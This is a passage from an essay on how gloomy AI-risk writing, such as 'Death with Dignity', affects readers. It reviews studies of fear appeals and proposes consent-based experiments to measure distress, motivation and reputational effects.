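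Gloom can also make some people doubt the message. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article that began with the same facts about global warming and ended either with disaster or with possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly that the world is just, the disastrous ending increased scepticism and the hopeful one reduced it. Feinberg and Willer argue that people who expect the world to be fair find it hard to believe that innocent children will suffer terribly. The experiment was small, but it suggests that despair could damage the cause even without distressing or discouraging anybody.

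The wider research on fear is more favourable to frightening messages. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covers more than 27,000 people, mostly in studies of health. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. Messages worked better when they also told people what to do about the danger.

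Most health warnings offer a remedy, such as a vaccine or a screening test, and fear is most useful when it comes with one. "Death with Dignity" offers no remedy that its author expects to work. Climate messages are a closer comparison, because one person's effort makes almost no difference to the climate. But climate change comes in degrees, so planting a tree does a little good whatever everyone else does. A reader who sees only two possible outcomes from AI, extinction or survival, may find it harder to see the point of a small contribution.

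These experiments also measure reactions within minutes of reading one message. Yudkowsky's readers might have followed him for years, trusted him more than they trusted any scientist, and kept thinking about his post for months.

### How to find out

All the evidence about the essays themselves comes from people's own explanations of why they felt or acted as they did, and these can be wrong. A researcher who became discouraged in April 2022 might blame Yudkowsky when the real cause was that month's run of impressive results from AI companies, or trouble at home.

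An experiment could separate these causes without frightening anyone who hadn't agreed to read about the subject. Many groups run introductory AI safety courses that last several weeks, and some already assign pessimistic essays. An organiser could randomly assign half the students to read "Death with Dignity" in the second week and the rest to read it in the seventh. From the third week to the sixth, only the first half would have read it. If they were more distressed or did less of the optional work in those weeks, the essay would be the likely reason. Students would need to know about the study beforehand, be free to skip the essay, and have somebody to talk to if it upset them.

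A second experiment could test the wording. One version of a short article would put p(doom) at 90% and another at 10%, and half the copies of each would also suggest something readers could do. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two of these four groups, the researchers would need about 400 people in each, or 1,600 in total. They could measure distress with a standard questionnaire, and motivation by offering a tedious task that really helps a safety project. To measure reputational damage, they would have to recruit people who had never heard of Yudkowsky and ask whether they wanted to read more by the same author.

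Researchers should contact everyone again a year later. The commenter who spent a year burned out and then joined the field would look burned out the first time and would be working in the field the second. Neither study would still include the man who left LessWrong in 2023, unless someone persuaded him to read about AI again.
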